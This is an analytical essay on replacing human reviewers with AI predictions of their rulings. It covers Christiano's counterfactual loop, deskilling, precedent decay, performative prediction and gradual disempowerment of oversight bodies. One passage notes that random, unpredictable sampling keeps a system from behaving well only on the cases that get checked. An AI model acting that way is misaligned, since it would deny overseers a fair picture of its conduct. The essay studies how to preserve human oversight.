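# The decay of human oversight bodies that AI predictions mostly replace

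## What it means to replace reviewers with predictions of their decisions

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor, approve or overrule what an automated system does. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes it a central safeguard for high-risk systems, and most other governance frameworks treat it as indispensable. In its simplest form, called the "human in the loop", a person approves each action before the system takes it. This works when there are few actions, but it is much harder with AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps without asking permission at each one. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), agents generate streams of micro-actions that may each matter little but can together do severe harm, and reviewing them continuously would defeat the purpose of deploying an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus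 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable.

In predicted review, an AI system estimates what a reviewer would have decided, acts on that estimate, and consults the real reviewer only occasionally. The review body is the person or group whose decisions the system predicts, such as a single reviewer, a court, a tribunal or a committee. The consultation rate is the share of cases that the real review body decides. Predicted review saves a great deal of human time, but a review body that rarely decides cases may lose its skill, its standing with the people it rules on, or any view of its own for the system to predict.

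### Christiano's counterfactual loop

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave predicted review an exact form in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an undated essay on the website Arbital. People who discuss autonomous machines, he notes, usually have three kinds of supervision in mind: none, a human who tells the system what to do, and a human who watches and may override it. He adds a "human in the counterfactual loop", which works like this:

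1. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one case in 100,000.
2. On heads, the system sends the case to a human with the relevant context. The human can take a long time over it, and the answer may arrive long after the system has acted.
3. On tails, the system consults nobody.
4. In both cases the system predicts what the human would say if the coin had come up heads, and it acts as if the human had actually said so.

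Even when the coin lands heads and the human answers, the system uses the predicted feedback. The predictor tries to predict the human's answer and learns from it, but that answer need not decide the case that prompted it. In a milder version, the human's ruling would decide the sampled case, which would make a considerable difference for a court or committee.

Christiano's reasons for the design are practical. Human time is expensive and human answers are slow, but a person who reviews only a small sample of decisions can oversee many machines and think for hours about a choice that a machine made in a second. Writing the goal down as a rule instead tends to go wrong. A trading system with the rule "buy whatever will be worth more tomorrow" might buy an asset that the authorities then freeze, or one that raises ethical or legal trouble. A system that predicts human objections could catch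 such cases without anyone having listed them. Any group could also take the place of the single human, and Christiano mentions a "democracy-in-the-loop" as the extreme case, which is possible because the answer can take so long to arrive. Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, recommended $50,000 for his work on the idea.

He also argues that when a system with a strong predictor fails, either the predictor was wrong or real human oversight would have failed too. The argument holds if the reviewers' abilities stay constant. If reviewers get worse through lack of practice, more failures will be ones that real oversight would also have let through. Comparing predictions with rulings will not reveal these failures, because a good predictor can accurately predict bad rulings.

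Christiano gives two reasons for not letting the probability of consultation fall to zero. The first is that a weak predictor may need regular rulings as training data. A sophisticated one could infer most of what it needs from other evidence, much as someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess the speaker's view of dropping them. The second, which he calls "keeping us sharp", is that a human who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. But he writes that this is "a very weak requirement", and it applies to the human operator, not to each machine. One person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day, or even a month.

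If that judgement is right, designers can consult reviewers almost as rarely as the predictor's accuracy allows. Otherwise, the predictor ends up learning from reviewers who no longer know the work, and its accuracy in predicting their decisions is no longer reassuring.

The opposite view has since become common. *The oversight paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum article that gives its author's views and not the Forum's, starts from the premise that overseers stay competent through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. On this account, a better system can weaken oversight because people hand it more of the work. The damage comes partly from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and partly from deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has done it for a time. Eventually the reviewer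 still signs off but can no longer tell whether to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarizes the worry as "oversight degrades the overseer".

The Forum's article supports some of its claims better than others. For automation bias, it cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots had the information they needed to catch a fault and still erred around 55% of the time. For deskilling, it offers a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts and may get worse at noticing what a draft has left out. It gives no measurements to support its conclusion that in many organisations the overseer could no longer do the job without the AI.

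### Advice, case selection and predicted review

The hypothetical lawyer looks at every contract, while Christiano's reviewer looks at almost no cases and judges the few they do see from scratch. People call both human oversight, but they could affect the human quite differently, so it helps to give three arrangements separate names.

Under advice, the AI recommends and a human decides every case. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) proposes this for institutional review boards, the committees that vet research on human subjects. Language models adapted to the boards' literature and records would screen applications, prepare a preliminary analysis and check rulings for consistency. The board's caseload stays the same, but its members may read the model's answer before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they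 see it first. If reviewers see the prediction before they rule, their ruling is a contaminated decision, which can't serve as an independent test of the prediction even if the ruling is sound.

Under case selection, the AI chooses which cases a human sees and handles the rest. Christiano described to Kumar a version in which evaluators receive only the decisions where their feedback would reduce uncertainty the most. In his example, a phone interrupts a call with a calendar alert, has no precedent for doing so, and sends the episode to an evaluator. Jain and five co-authors (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a related method at Google DeepMind that combines AI and human ratings according to how confident the AI rater is. The humans get fewer and harder cases, which may give them good practice, but they are unlikely to see a case where the AI is confident and wrong.

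Under predicted review with sampling, the AI acts on its forecast and the humans decide a random sample of cases. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) gives two conditions that make the sample informative. First, the prediction must not influence anyone who produces the human answer, so the system hides its output until the two are compared. Second, the selection must be random in a way that the system cannot anticipate. It then cannot behave well only on the cases that will be checked, so its record on those cases is a fair guide to the others.

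Reviewers are less prone to automation bias under sampling than under advice, because they never see the machine's answer, but they are more likely to lose practice. Real systems also don't fit neatly into these categories. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, has an "auto mode" that spares its users many permission prompts, and a committee could easily use advice for its hard applications and predictions for the rest.

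### A falling share and a falling workload

A low consultation rate need not mean an idle reviewer. If *N* cases arise in a given period and the consultation rate is *p*, the review body decides *N* × *p* of them on average. The same rate gives wildly different workloads:

| Cases arising | Consultation rate | Cases the review body decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 a day | 0.001% | 10 a day |
| 2,000 a year | 0.001% | 1 in 50 years |
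| 2,000 a year | 2% | 40 a year |
| 20,000 a year | 10% | 2,000 a year |

Ten careful reviews a day is a full-time job. A reviewer with that workload may well be sharper than one who used to approve hundreds of cases in a hurry, which is the strongest point in Christiano's favour. The last row shows that reviewers can also keep in practice when the caseload grows. A committee that once decided all of its 2,000 cases a year, and now decides a tenth of 20,000, gets as much practice as before, although its share of the decisions has fallen by 90%.

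In the second row, by contrast, the body sits once every 50 years on average. Because each coin flip is independent, there is about a 37% chance that a given 50-year stretch passes with no sitting. A member who serves a five-year term has roughly a one in ten chance of ever deciding a case. Christiano's example of a human who steps in once a century is close to this rate.

His answer is pooling, with one operator for a warehouse full of machines. That suits a reviewer whose expertise covers thousands of similar machines. It suits courts and committees less well because they have jurisdictions. A hospital's ethics committee answers for that hospital's studies and cannot take another hospital's cases to stay in practice. Such a body needs a much higher rate, perhaps thousands of times higher, to get a modest amount of work. Pooling also doesn't help a democracy-in-the-loop, because a whole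 electorate cannot deliberate on ten cases a day, no matter how many the machines produce.

Even a healthy total can hide a shortage. Suppose one case in a thousand raises a question that nobody has faced before. Ten random reviews a day will turn up such a case about once in 100 days. Forty a year will turn one up about once in 25 years. The reviewers stay in practice on routine cases and get next to none on the cases where their judgement is worth most. (How many reviewed cases it takes to check a predictor's accuracy is a separate, statistical question.)

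Very low rates may also change how people behave when they are finally consulted. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, raised this problem in *Humans get different counterfactuals*, which discusses AI designs that rely on events of some tiny probability ε. People who experience such an event may conclude that their model of the world is wrong and act strangely. Armstrong's remedy is to add a more common event that looks the same to them. If an ordinary fault blocks a signal 1% of the time, and the rare event blocks it with probability ε, people who see a blocked signal will attribute it to the ordinary fault with a probability of about 1 − 100ε, or 99.9% for ε = 0.001%. Similarly, members of a committee that convenes for the first time in decades may reasonably suspect that something has gone wrong and rule more severely than they would have in an ordinary week. The predictor would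 then learn from rulings that are unrepresentative because they are rare.

### Skill, legitimacy and independent standards

When Christiano writes about keeping people sharp, he is concerned with people forgetting how to do the job. A review body can lose at least two things besides that skill.

Skill is the ability to decide cases well without help. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, defines deskilling as the atrophy of an ability that a person once had, through sustained disuse while AI does the task. That definition leaves out new committee members who never acquired the ability, and committees replace their members over time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who start out with AI agents may never develop the foundations of expertise. Legitimacy is people's acceptance of the body's right to decide, even when it decides against them. Independent standards are criteria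 that the body forms and revises through its own reasoning, so a predictor can get them wrong.

In an invented example, an ethics committee of nine at a large hospital used to decide 2,000 research applications a year. A system trained on the committee's past rulings now answers nearly all of them, and the committee meets twice a year.

Suppose first that a committee's members lose only their skill at reading protocols. Researchers still respect the committee, and its members still debate for themselves what a patient must understand before consenting. But then an application comes in with a dosing schedule that would have alarmed any of them when they read forty protocols a week. They approve the application, which they would have refused on principle if they had noticed the problem.

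Now suppose that only legitimacy fails, while the members keep in practice on old files and reason as well as they ever did. The system has approved each of a cardiologist's last eleven studies within an hour. The twelfth goes by chance to the committee, which refuses it after two months. She has never met its nine members and wants to know why they should decide her study when a machine decides everyone else's. Other researchers agree with her, and the hospital's management quietly lets the study go ahead. The committee's veto has become a dormant power, meaning a legal power of review that remains in force but has not been used for a long time, and the first attempt to use it has failed.

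A committee can lose its independent standards while still appearing to work well. Suppose its members catch errors and researchers accept their rulings, but over the years the members have learned what "the committee's position" is from the system's decisions, which make up nearly all of the recent record. When someone proposes a kind of study that did not exist when the system was trained, they ask what the system would probably decide. Agreement between the committee and the system rises to 99%. The hospital takes this as proof that the system is an excellent predictor, but the figure would be the same if the committee had simply come to copy it. Hiding the prediction in each new case would not restore the members' independence, because they have already absorbed the system's criteria.

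The last of these losses weakens Christiano's argument the most. He counts it as an advantage of his design that the predicted response can change with circumstances, provided that the predictor can tell how the human would respond. That requires a human who would have a response of their own. His companion puzzle, *The absentee billionaire*, rests on the same assumption. A rich man named Hugh wakes for ten minutes a day, spends ten million dollars, and needs a system that serves his goal while he sleeps. The puzzle takes his goal as given and does not cover whether he would still know what he wanted after years of ten-minute days, surrounded by the work of the system that serves him.

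### Why the evidence is indirect

No study has followed a review body from a full caseload down to rare consultation. Such a study would take years and would need records of how well the body decided, how far people accepted its rulings and what criteria it used, both before the AI system arrived and long afterwards. Few institutions keep such records. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI wrote in its July 2026 report that nobody has yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement (quoted in the World Council of Churches' *AI accountability before or after the fact*).

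Deskilling is the best studied of the three losses, but the field evidence for it is still thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists one contested observational study of doctors, a well-established pattern from aviation, and a number of small or correlational findings. As counterevidence, it cites a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That result concerns everyday devices and general mental health, so it has little to do with whether a tribunal can still judge a hard case, but it is a reason not to assume that every aid weakens its user.

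The closest evidence on legitimacy and independent standards comes from institutions that only partly resemble predicted review. Officials who receive algorithmic advice still decide every case, so their behaviour is better evidence of how advice contaminates decisions than of the effects of disuse. Courts that hold few trials have lost practice because parties settle instead, but those parties bargain based on what a judge or jury would probably decide and are free to reject the bargain. Some constitutional powers have gone unused for decades, but no machine has issued rulings in their place.

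## Theories of how prediction could wear down the body it predicts

In 1897 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. wrote that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Aidid and Alarie quote this sentence in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Make Law Radically Better* to show that prediction has long been a goal in law. Holmes was thinking of a client who wants advice. His test case was a "bad man" who cares nothing for duty and regards the law only as an accurate forecast of the ruling, because he just wants to stay out of prison and avoid paying damages.

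The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that this account is incomplete because it fails for the judge. A judge who wonders what the law requires needs a standard that justifies her decision, and a forecast of her own ruling would give her no reason to rule either way. Hart compared her to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's word is final, and players do well to predict it, but the scorer is applying a scoring rule and can apply it wrongly. If the rule were "the score is whatever the scorer says", the scorer would have no standard to apply.

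Predicted review answers a client's question, how the body would decide, where someone used to answer a judge's question, how it should decide. This may do no harm as long as somebody still answers the judge's question. Similarly, when an American federal judge must apply state law on a point the state's highest court has never ruled on, the judge predicts how that court would rule, and in most states can also send it the question. This works because the state court, when asked, decides for its own reasons. If its judges started to rely on federal judges' predictions for the answer, neither court would be applying a standard any more. An ethics committee that consults a predictor of its own decisions about a new kind of study is in the same position as those state judges.

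### The legal singularity and its critics

Benjamin Alarie, a law professor in Toronto who co-founded a company that forecasts court rulings, makes the most ambitious case for prediction. In *The Path of the Law* (2016), titled after Holmes's essay, he coined the term "legal singularity". He and Abdi Aidid developed the idea into a book, *The Legal Singularity* (2023). They mean a state in which the law is functionally complete, so that practically any legal question gets an immediate and just answer. According to the University of Toronto Faculty of Law's description of their thesis, the law would become far more complex in its details yet far easier to know.

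Aidid and Alarie start from the real harms of uncertain law, which favours people who can afford good advice and lets powerful parties exploit the gaps. To show that machines can reduce the uncertainty, they cite their own models, which predict the outcome of cases under the economic substance doctrine with more than 90% accuracy. The doctrine is a US tax rule against transactions that have no real purpose besides saving tax. Aidid and Alarie do not want to replace judges, and they expect judges to keep deciding cases, with better information.

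Frank Pasquale and Glyn Cashwell had made a version of Hart's complaint in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviourism* (2018). Researchers who feed past opinions to an algorithm to forecast new ones, they argued, treat a court as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. That view leaves out persuasion. Advocates try to give a court a reason to do something it might not otherwise have done, and a forecast based on earlier outcomes has no obvious way to account for a reason that nobody has yet offered.

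In their book, Aidid and Alarie reply that such critics defend complexity for its own sake and cast lawyers as an elite who alone can read the law, according to *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026). They point to evidence that US federal courts misclassify cases in ways that predictably hurt women and people of colour. They also say that predictive tools, like judges, work from established rules and facts. This is a good reply on behalf of litigants who can't afford a lawyer, but it leaves open where the established rules will come from once most people act on predictions.

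Markou, a legal scholar and one of the critics, develops that point. In earlier work, he and Simon Deakin described two processes in legal reasoning. Courts correct past errors through appeals and repeated litigation, and a model that learns from past rulings can imitate this. Lawyers also stretch existing categories to cover facts that nobody foresaw, sometimes breaking with precedent. Markou thinks machine learning cannot capture this second, creative process. He cites Reuben Binns, who notes that one new ruling can overturn a whole line of precedent, whereas one new data point leaves most of a trained model unchanged.

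That technical claim is now less convincing, because it fits a statistical model of thousands of old cases better than a current language model, which can read a new ruling and apply it the same day. Markou's stronger argument is that people and regulators increasingly act on what they expect a court to decide, so some conflicts disappear before anyone argues them and the court gets fewer chances to change its mind. No model can apply a ruling that the court never made. Barnett and Ormerod similarly worry, in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, that AI that advises parties on their chances may mean even fewer civil cases reach trial, which would slow the development of the common law.

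Markou goes further and argues that a fully predictive system would no longer be law. He relies on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who defines law as legal communications that respond to earlier ones over time, so delay, argument and giving reasons are part of what law is. Markou concedes that the replacement might be better on its merits. Someone who rejects Luhmann's definition can therefore ignore the question of whether the system counts as law, but still has to deal with the shrinking supply of rulings.

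Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, raises a similar worry about hybrid courts, in which an AI either assists a judge or decides first and leaves appeals to a human. Common law is already conservative because courts follow precedent, and she argues that turning rules and procedures into software adds a new barrier to change. A court whose law has stagnated may also lose legitimacy. Human behaviour can add to this barrier. Judges who attract more criticism when they depart from an algorithm's recommendation will depart from it less, and the job may stop appealing to people who wanted to exercise judgement.

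In an experiment, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues asked programmers to write software that would issue speeding tickets from the same driving data. When programmers were told to follow the letter of the law, their software issued about 498 tickets on average; when they were told to follow its intent, it issued 1.5. A traffic court could settle on one of these readings over many cases, but with software someone has to choose before the first case arrives.

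Lock-in is a weaker claim about machines than it first appears, because software is easier to change than precedent. A company can retrain a model overnight, while an appeal takes years. But retraining only helps if there are new decisions to learn from. A company can update an old model of a court that still sits by training it on recent rulings. If the court has almost stopped sitting, even a newly trained model will mostly reflect how it ruled in the past.

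### Precedent as a stock that needs new rulings

The economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner, later a federal judge, worked out what happens when the supply of rulings changes. Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, treated a body of precedents as capital, much like a factory's machinery. It yields a service, which is information about what the law permits, and it wears out. A ruling about a collision between two horse-drawn wagons loses value once people drive cars. If *K*(*t*) is the stock in year *t*, *I*(*t*) is the number of new precedents added that year, and δ is the share of the stock's value lost each year, then:

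*K*(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)*K*(*t*) + *I*(*t*)

The stock stops changing when new rulings replace what has decayed, which happens at *K* = *I*/δ. If a tribunal issues 100 useful rulings a year and δ is 5%, its stock settles at 2,000. If a predictor then takes over most of its work and the tribunal issues only 5 rulings a year, the long-run stock falls to 100. The decline is slow because the old rulings are still worth something. The stock is about 1,238 after ten years and 781 after twenty. Someone who evaluated the new arrangement after two or three years would find little wrong with it.

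To estimate δ, Landes and Posner counted the ages of the cases that judges cited. Their main sample was 658 federal appeals decisions from 1974 and 1975. If judges cited the rulings of 1950 less often than the number of opinions written in 1950 would lead one to expect, the shortfall measured how far those rulings had decayed. Most of the rates came out between 2% and 7% a year, so 5% is a reasonable middle value. But the spread was wide. For the appeals courts' own precedents, the rate was about 4% in common law, 12% in labour law and 33% in civil rights law, which was then changing fast. Some of these figures rest on few cases. The difference matters a great deal when a body cuts its rulings by 95%:

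| Years after the cut | Share of the old stock left, δ = 5% | Share of the old stock left, δ = 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 69% |
| 5 | 79% | 18% |
| 10 | 62% | 7% |
| 20 | 39% | 5% |

A committee that reviews new medical technology, or a board that rules on what AI agents may do, is probably closer to the right-hand column.

A constant rate of decay is also a simplification. Lee Epstein's Jotwell review (2014) describes a later study by Ryan Black and James Spriggs, who followed all 6,299 US Supreme Court decisions from the 1946 to 2004 terms. Those precedents lost about 80% of their value between years one and twenty, much of it in the first couple of years, and declined only slightly after year fifteen. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a body that nearly stops ruling would lose its most useful precedents sooner than the 5% column suggests, but would keep some old, settled ones longer.

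The model counts all rulings as equal, although some last much longer than others. Landes and Posner expected Supreme Court precedents to decay more slowly than those of the appeals courts, and in 13 of 16 comparisons they did. Their explanation is that the Court hears roughly the same number of cases each year while the number of disputes grows enormously, so it picks cases that raise general questions, and general rulings stay useful for longer. This suggests that a small review body could help maintain its standards by choosing its cases well, since five well-chosen rulings could be worth far more than five ordinary ones. Reviewing a random sample would lose that advantage, because most of the cases would be ordinary.

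Landes and Posner argue that out-of-court settlements add almost nothing to the stock of precedent, because even a published settlement reveals little about what the rule is. Predicted decisions similarly add little, because any information they contain about the body's views came from its earlier rulings. They may even be worse than settlements in one respect, because nobody mistakes a settlement for a judgment, whereas a hospital might well file its AI system's approvals alongside its committee's own. The record would then seem to grow every year while the part that came from people shrank.

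Most litigants also have little reason to want a precedent, because they will never face the same issue again. Private arbitration attracts them because it settles the dispute without the expense of producing one. Landes and Posner thought this could justify public subsidies for courts, or even a tax on arbitration. In *Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979) they added that private judges have little incentive to write precedents, since most of the benefit goes to strangers. A company or hospital that uses predicted review is in the same position. It saves the cost of a hearing today, but whoever needs guidance in ten years will have to do without the ruling.

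All this concerns courts that publish reasons and cite them. An ethics committee may keep only brief minutes, so that its standards exist mainly in its members' memories and are lost when they leave. For such a body, δ could be much higher than the citation counts show. Citation counts also measure only which rulings judges still find useful, not whether the judges have kept their skill or whether the public still accepts their authority.

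### Whether uncertainty brings the cases back

Landes and Posner thought the stock of precedents would replenish itself. People go to court when they disagree about who would win. As precedents decay, or when a new statute makes them obsolete, forecasts become less reliable and start to diverge. More disputes then reach court, the court produces new precedents, and uncertainty falls again. They suggested that this is how English and American law has managed for almost a thousand years without paying anyone to bring the cases that make the rules.

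An invented dispute over $100,000 under an old, unclear law illustrates the mechanism. The plaintiff thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, and the defendant puts her chance at 35%. A trial would cost each side $15,000 more than a settlement. She expects $70,000 from a trial, less $15,000 in costs, so she won't settle for less than $55,000. He expects to lose $35,000 plus his own $15,000 in costs, so he won't pay more than $50,000. No settlement satisfies both, so they go to trial, and the court gets a chance to clarify the law.

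Now both of them consult the same predictor, which puts her chance at 60%. She will accept anything above $45,000 and he will pay anything up to $75,000, so they settle. They would have settled just as readily if the 60% had been badly wrong. Decayed law brings cases back to court through disagreement between the two sides' forecasts. A shared predictor removes that disagreement even if the outcome is still uncertain, so the cases no longer return.

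Under predicted review, the system makes the only forecast of what the committee would say, and acts on it. A researcher whose study the system approves has no reason to complain, and the patients who might have one probably don't know that the committee never met. Cases return to the committee only if the system detects that what it learned is out of date. A system that learned mainly from old rulings may not detect this, because those rulings contain no examples of the circumstances that have since made them obsolete.

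The mechanism could survive in several ways. A well-calibrated predictor (one whose 60% forecasts come true about 60% of the time) should become less confident as the rulings it learned from get older. Christiano's idea of sending reviewers the most uncertain cases would then return work to the committee just when recent rulings are scarce. Two rival predictors with different training would sometimes disagree. A right to demand a human hearing also helps, at least for people who know they have lost. Sending the committee a random sample of cases guarantees a minimum number of rulings however confident the system is, though it doesn't provide extra cases when existing rulings are out of date.

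An empty docket doesn't prove that a court has decayed. It can mean that everybody knows the law or that everybody trusts the same mistaken forecast, and outsiders can't tell which. Landes and Posner describe a "superprecedent" so clear that it prevents disputes from arising, so nobody needs to cite it, though they thought such cases were rare. US trials have grown rarer for decades without a rebound, and clearer law and cheaper settlement are both possible explanations. To find out whether the law is clear or the forecast is wrong, someone has to give a sample of apparently easy cases to people who haven't seen the forecast.

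### Predictions that change the rulings

Besides affecting how many cases the body hears, the predictor can affect what the body decides in those cases.

Suppose reviewers see the system's prediction before they rule. Without seeing it, they would disagree with it in 200 of 1,000 cases. After seeing it, they defer to it in 150 of those cases and record only 50 disagreements. The predictor therefore looks 95% accurate, although it matches the reviewers' independent judgement only 80% of the time.

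Records of disagreement alone cannot show whether reviewers agree with the system or give way to it. If *D* is the share of cases in which reviewers would disagree and *g* is the share of those in which they give way, then measured disagreement is *D* × (1 − *g*). A measured rate of 5 percent could mean that reviewers would disagree in only 5 percent of cases and never give way, or that they would disagree in half of all cases and give way in nine tenths of those. Telling these apart requires some reviewers to rule without seeing the prediction. Finding out how often real officials give way requires experiments.

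A reviewer is right to change her mind if the system identifies a drug interaction she missed, and many of the 150 changed rulings may be improvements. They are still contaminated, though, and a hospital that cites the 95% figure to justify consulting its reviewers less often is relying on a number that their deference helped to produce.

Matters get more complicated when the system learns from those rulings. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave a general theory of this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the thing it predicts. For example, a forecast that a borrower will default leads the bank to charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, but in their theory the source depends on the model in use, so each retraining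 changes the data for the next one. They call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that its own use generates, so retraining leaves it unchanged. They proved that, under some technical conditions, repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions. They also proved that a stable model need not be the best one available.

Under the theory, partial deference slows a system's learning of a review body's real standard but doesn't stop it, as long as that standard stays fixed. In an invented example, a committee would on its own approve 40% of studies that pay volunteers unusually large sums, but the system predicts 60%. The members see the prediction and move three quarters of the way from their own standard towards it, so they approve 55%. The system retrains on those rulings and predicts 55%, the members then approve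 about 51%, and the cycle repeats. After five rounds the prediction is within five percentage points of the committee's real standard, and it keeps getting closer. If the members deferred completely, they would approve whatever share the system first predicted, so the system would look perfect and learn nothing.

The outcome changes if the members' own standard drifts. Suppose that after each round their private view also moves a quarter of the way towards the system's forecast. The system comes down from 60%, the committee comes up from 40%, and they meet at 50%. They now agree completely, and would do so even if the members ruled without seeing the forecast. But if the system had started at 80%, they would have met at 60%. The committee's final standard therefore depends partly on the system's initial error, and no later test of agreement will reveal this.

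How much a real body would drift is unknown, and the example assumes that the body hears enough cases for the system to learn from. Rare consultation makes the problem worse because the system gets few rulings to correct itself with, and the members get few chances to reason for themselves while the system's decisions accumulate around them. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, makes a similar claim about legal practice in general. It argues that litigators who rely on statistical tools work differently, and that this changes the law in the long run. This can happen without a judge ever seeing a forecast, if lawyers stop bringing the arguments that their tools rate as hopeless.

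### Institutions that stop needing their reviewers

Other theories start from institutions as a whole rather than one body at a time. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that the way AI systems work wears down universities, the press and the rule of law, and they call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". (Hartzog also worked on the speeding-ticket experiment.) The paper treats an institution as a set of shared norms and roles, which lasts because people pass on its knowledge, argue within its rules and accept its authority.

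Paul Horwitz's Jotwell review (2026) summarizes three charges against AI from the work it reviews. The first is that AI erodes expertise, because people who hand over their thinking interrupt the slow process by which one generation passes its know-how to the next. The second is that AI short-circuits decisions by removing the moments of reflection and conflict when someone might object and the institution might change course. The third is that AI isolates people, who then lose the habit of dealing with colleagues who disagree with them.

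When a review committee meets, even its most junior member can say that something about a study bothers her, and occasionally she persuades the others. An AI that predicts the committee's decision may get the outcome right almost every time, but it gives her no chance to speak. This loss is hard to measure because most objections fail, and their value comes from the few that succeed. A system trained on final rulings also learns little about the arguments that nearly changed them, because the rulings contain little about those arguments.

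Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied by asking what AI makes institutions worse "relative to", according to the summary in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to be, where people deliberate openly and share a purpose. Real institutions often fall short of this, and AI might repair some of their faults. Jotwell quotes his example of someone who cannot afford a lawyer. That person's alternative to imperfect AI help is no help at all, so a comparison with a competent lawyer is irrelevant.

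Perlman's question can fairly be asked of every theory in this field. A committee that hurries through 2,000 applications a year may have very little reflection to lose, and its junior member may have learned long ago to keep quiet. A predictor that freed it to spend a day on each of 40 applications could restore some of the deliberation that Hartzog and Silbey value. But this reply works better for the first few years than for the long run, because it rests on a comparison with the committee as it is today. Hartzog and Silbey are asking who will sit on the committee in twenty years and how those people will have learned the work.

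Horwitz thinks the baseline question somewhat misses their point, though he takes from it that the decline started earlier. Trust in institutions had been falling for years, and many of their members had already stopped respecting roles and rules. In his view, AI may be speeding up a decline that was already happening. The effect of prediction is therefore hard to isolate, because a review body that loses standing after it adopts a predictor might have lost it anyway.

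*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, gives a reason to expect institutions to let such oversight bodies decline. It argues that people influence economies, states and cultures both through explicit controls, such as votes and consumer choice, and because these systems need people to work, pay taxes and cooperate. A government that depends on its citizens' labour and taxes has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work, that dependence fades, and the explicit controls weaken too because much of their strength came from it. Losses in one area also lead to losses in another, as when people with less economic power have less political influence. None of this requires an AI system to seek power, and the result could be permanent.

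A hospital's ethics committee has leverage because it holds a formal veto and because the hospital can't run its studies until somebody reads the applications. Management gives the committee a budget, a secretary and good members for the second reason. Once a predictor handles the applications, the hospital needs the committee only to rule on an occasional one as training data. Management cuts the budget, the best members leave, and the rulings get worse. The predictor then looks better by comparison, so the hospital sends the committee even fewer applications.

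Legislators can interrupt that sequence by requiring a committee to exist, setting a minimum caseload and giving it a budget that management can't change. Kulveit and his colleagues are writing about whole societies, where no outside authority is left to impose such rules, as there is for a single hospital. Their argument therefore applies best to bodies at the top of a system, such as a constitutional court or a national regulator, whose funding depends on the officials they review.

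### A model with invented rates of decay

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to put numbers on this process. Sahoo argues that governments neglect slow, invisible risks in favour of visible crises, hand more decisions to AI in order to keep up, and lose the ability to take them back. *C*(*t*) is the human capacity to contest AI decisions, and it changes as follows:

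*C*(*t*+1) = *C*(*t*) × (1 − δ*D*(*t*) − α × [1 if the capacity goes unused, otherwise 0])

Here *D*(*t*) is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. The erosion rate δ, which is unrelated to the decay of precedents, is 8% a year, and the extra loss from disuse, α, is 9%. A body that delegates everything and never sits would lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year, leaving about 16% of its original capacity after ten years. Sahoo reports that institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years.

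These figures are not measurements, although measurements of this kind would be very useful. The paper cites twelve works in support of them, but at least three do not fit Sahoo's claims. Sahoo's source for a loss of 10–20% a month in complex skills without practice is *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, by Stephan Lewandowsky and two colleagues. That article concerns memory over seconds and argues that time alone does not cause forgetting. The source for a yearly loss of 8% during the privatisation of British prisons is a book from 1989, three years before Britain's first privately run prison opened. The source for losses when staff change roles is a paper on superintelligence and corporate capitalism.

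The arithmetic is also wrong. Sahoo says that monthly losses of 5–20% scale to 8–12% a year, but a loss of 5% a month compounds to about 46% a year, and 20% a month to about 93%. A few lines later in the same appendix, Sahoo converts 10–20% a month into 60–95% a year, and then describes the 9% rate as conservative. A check against US budget data has a similar flaw, putting 2007 spending on prevention at both $150 billion and 86% of all federal spending, which was well over $2 trillion. The 8% and 9% rates are assumptions rather than findings.

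Sahoo also ran the model with other rates. Lower rates moved the point of no return to 40–50 years, and higher rates moved it to 8–12. Sahoo treats its arrival in every run as a sign of robustness, but it follows from the form of the equation, which multiplies capacity each year by a number that is at most 1. Capacity can therefore stay level or fall, but never recover. Landes and Posner's equation has a term for new investment, while Sahoo's has no equivalent for training, practice or new cases.

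Adding such a term changes the conclusion. Suppose regular practice restores ten points of capacity a year, on a scale where the original level is 100. Even with a loss of 17% a year, capacity then levels off at about 59 instead of sinking towards zero. At Sahoo's lowest rates, which add up to 5%, the same practice would keep it at 100. Whether a rarely consulted body can stay competent therefore depends on how fast its members lose their skill and how much of it practice restores, and both have to be measured.

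## Trials and experiments on skill lost while AI does the work

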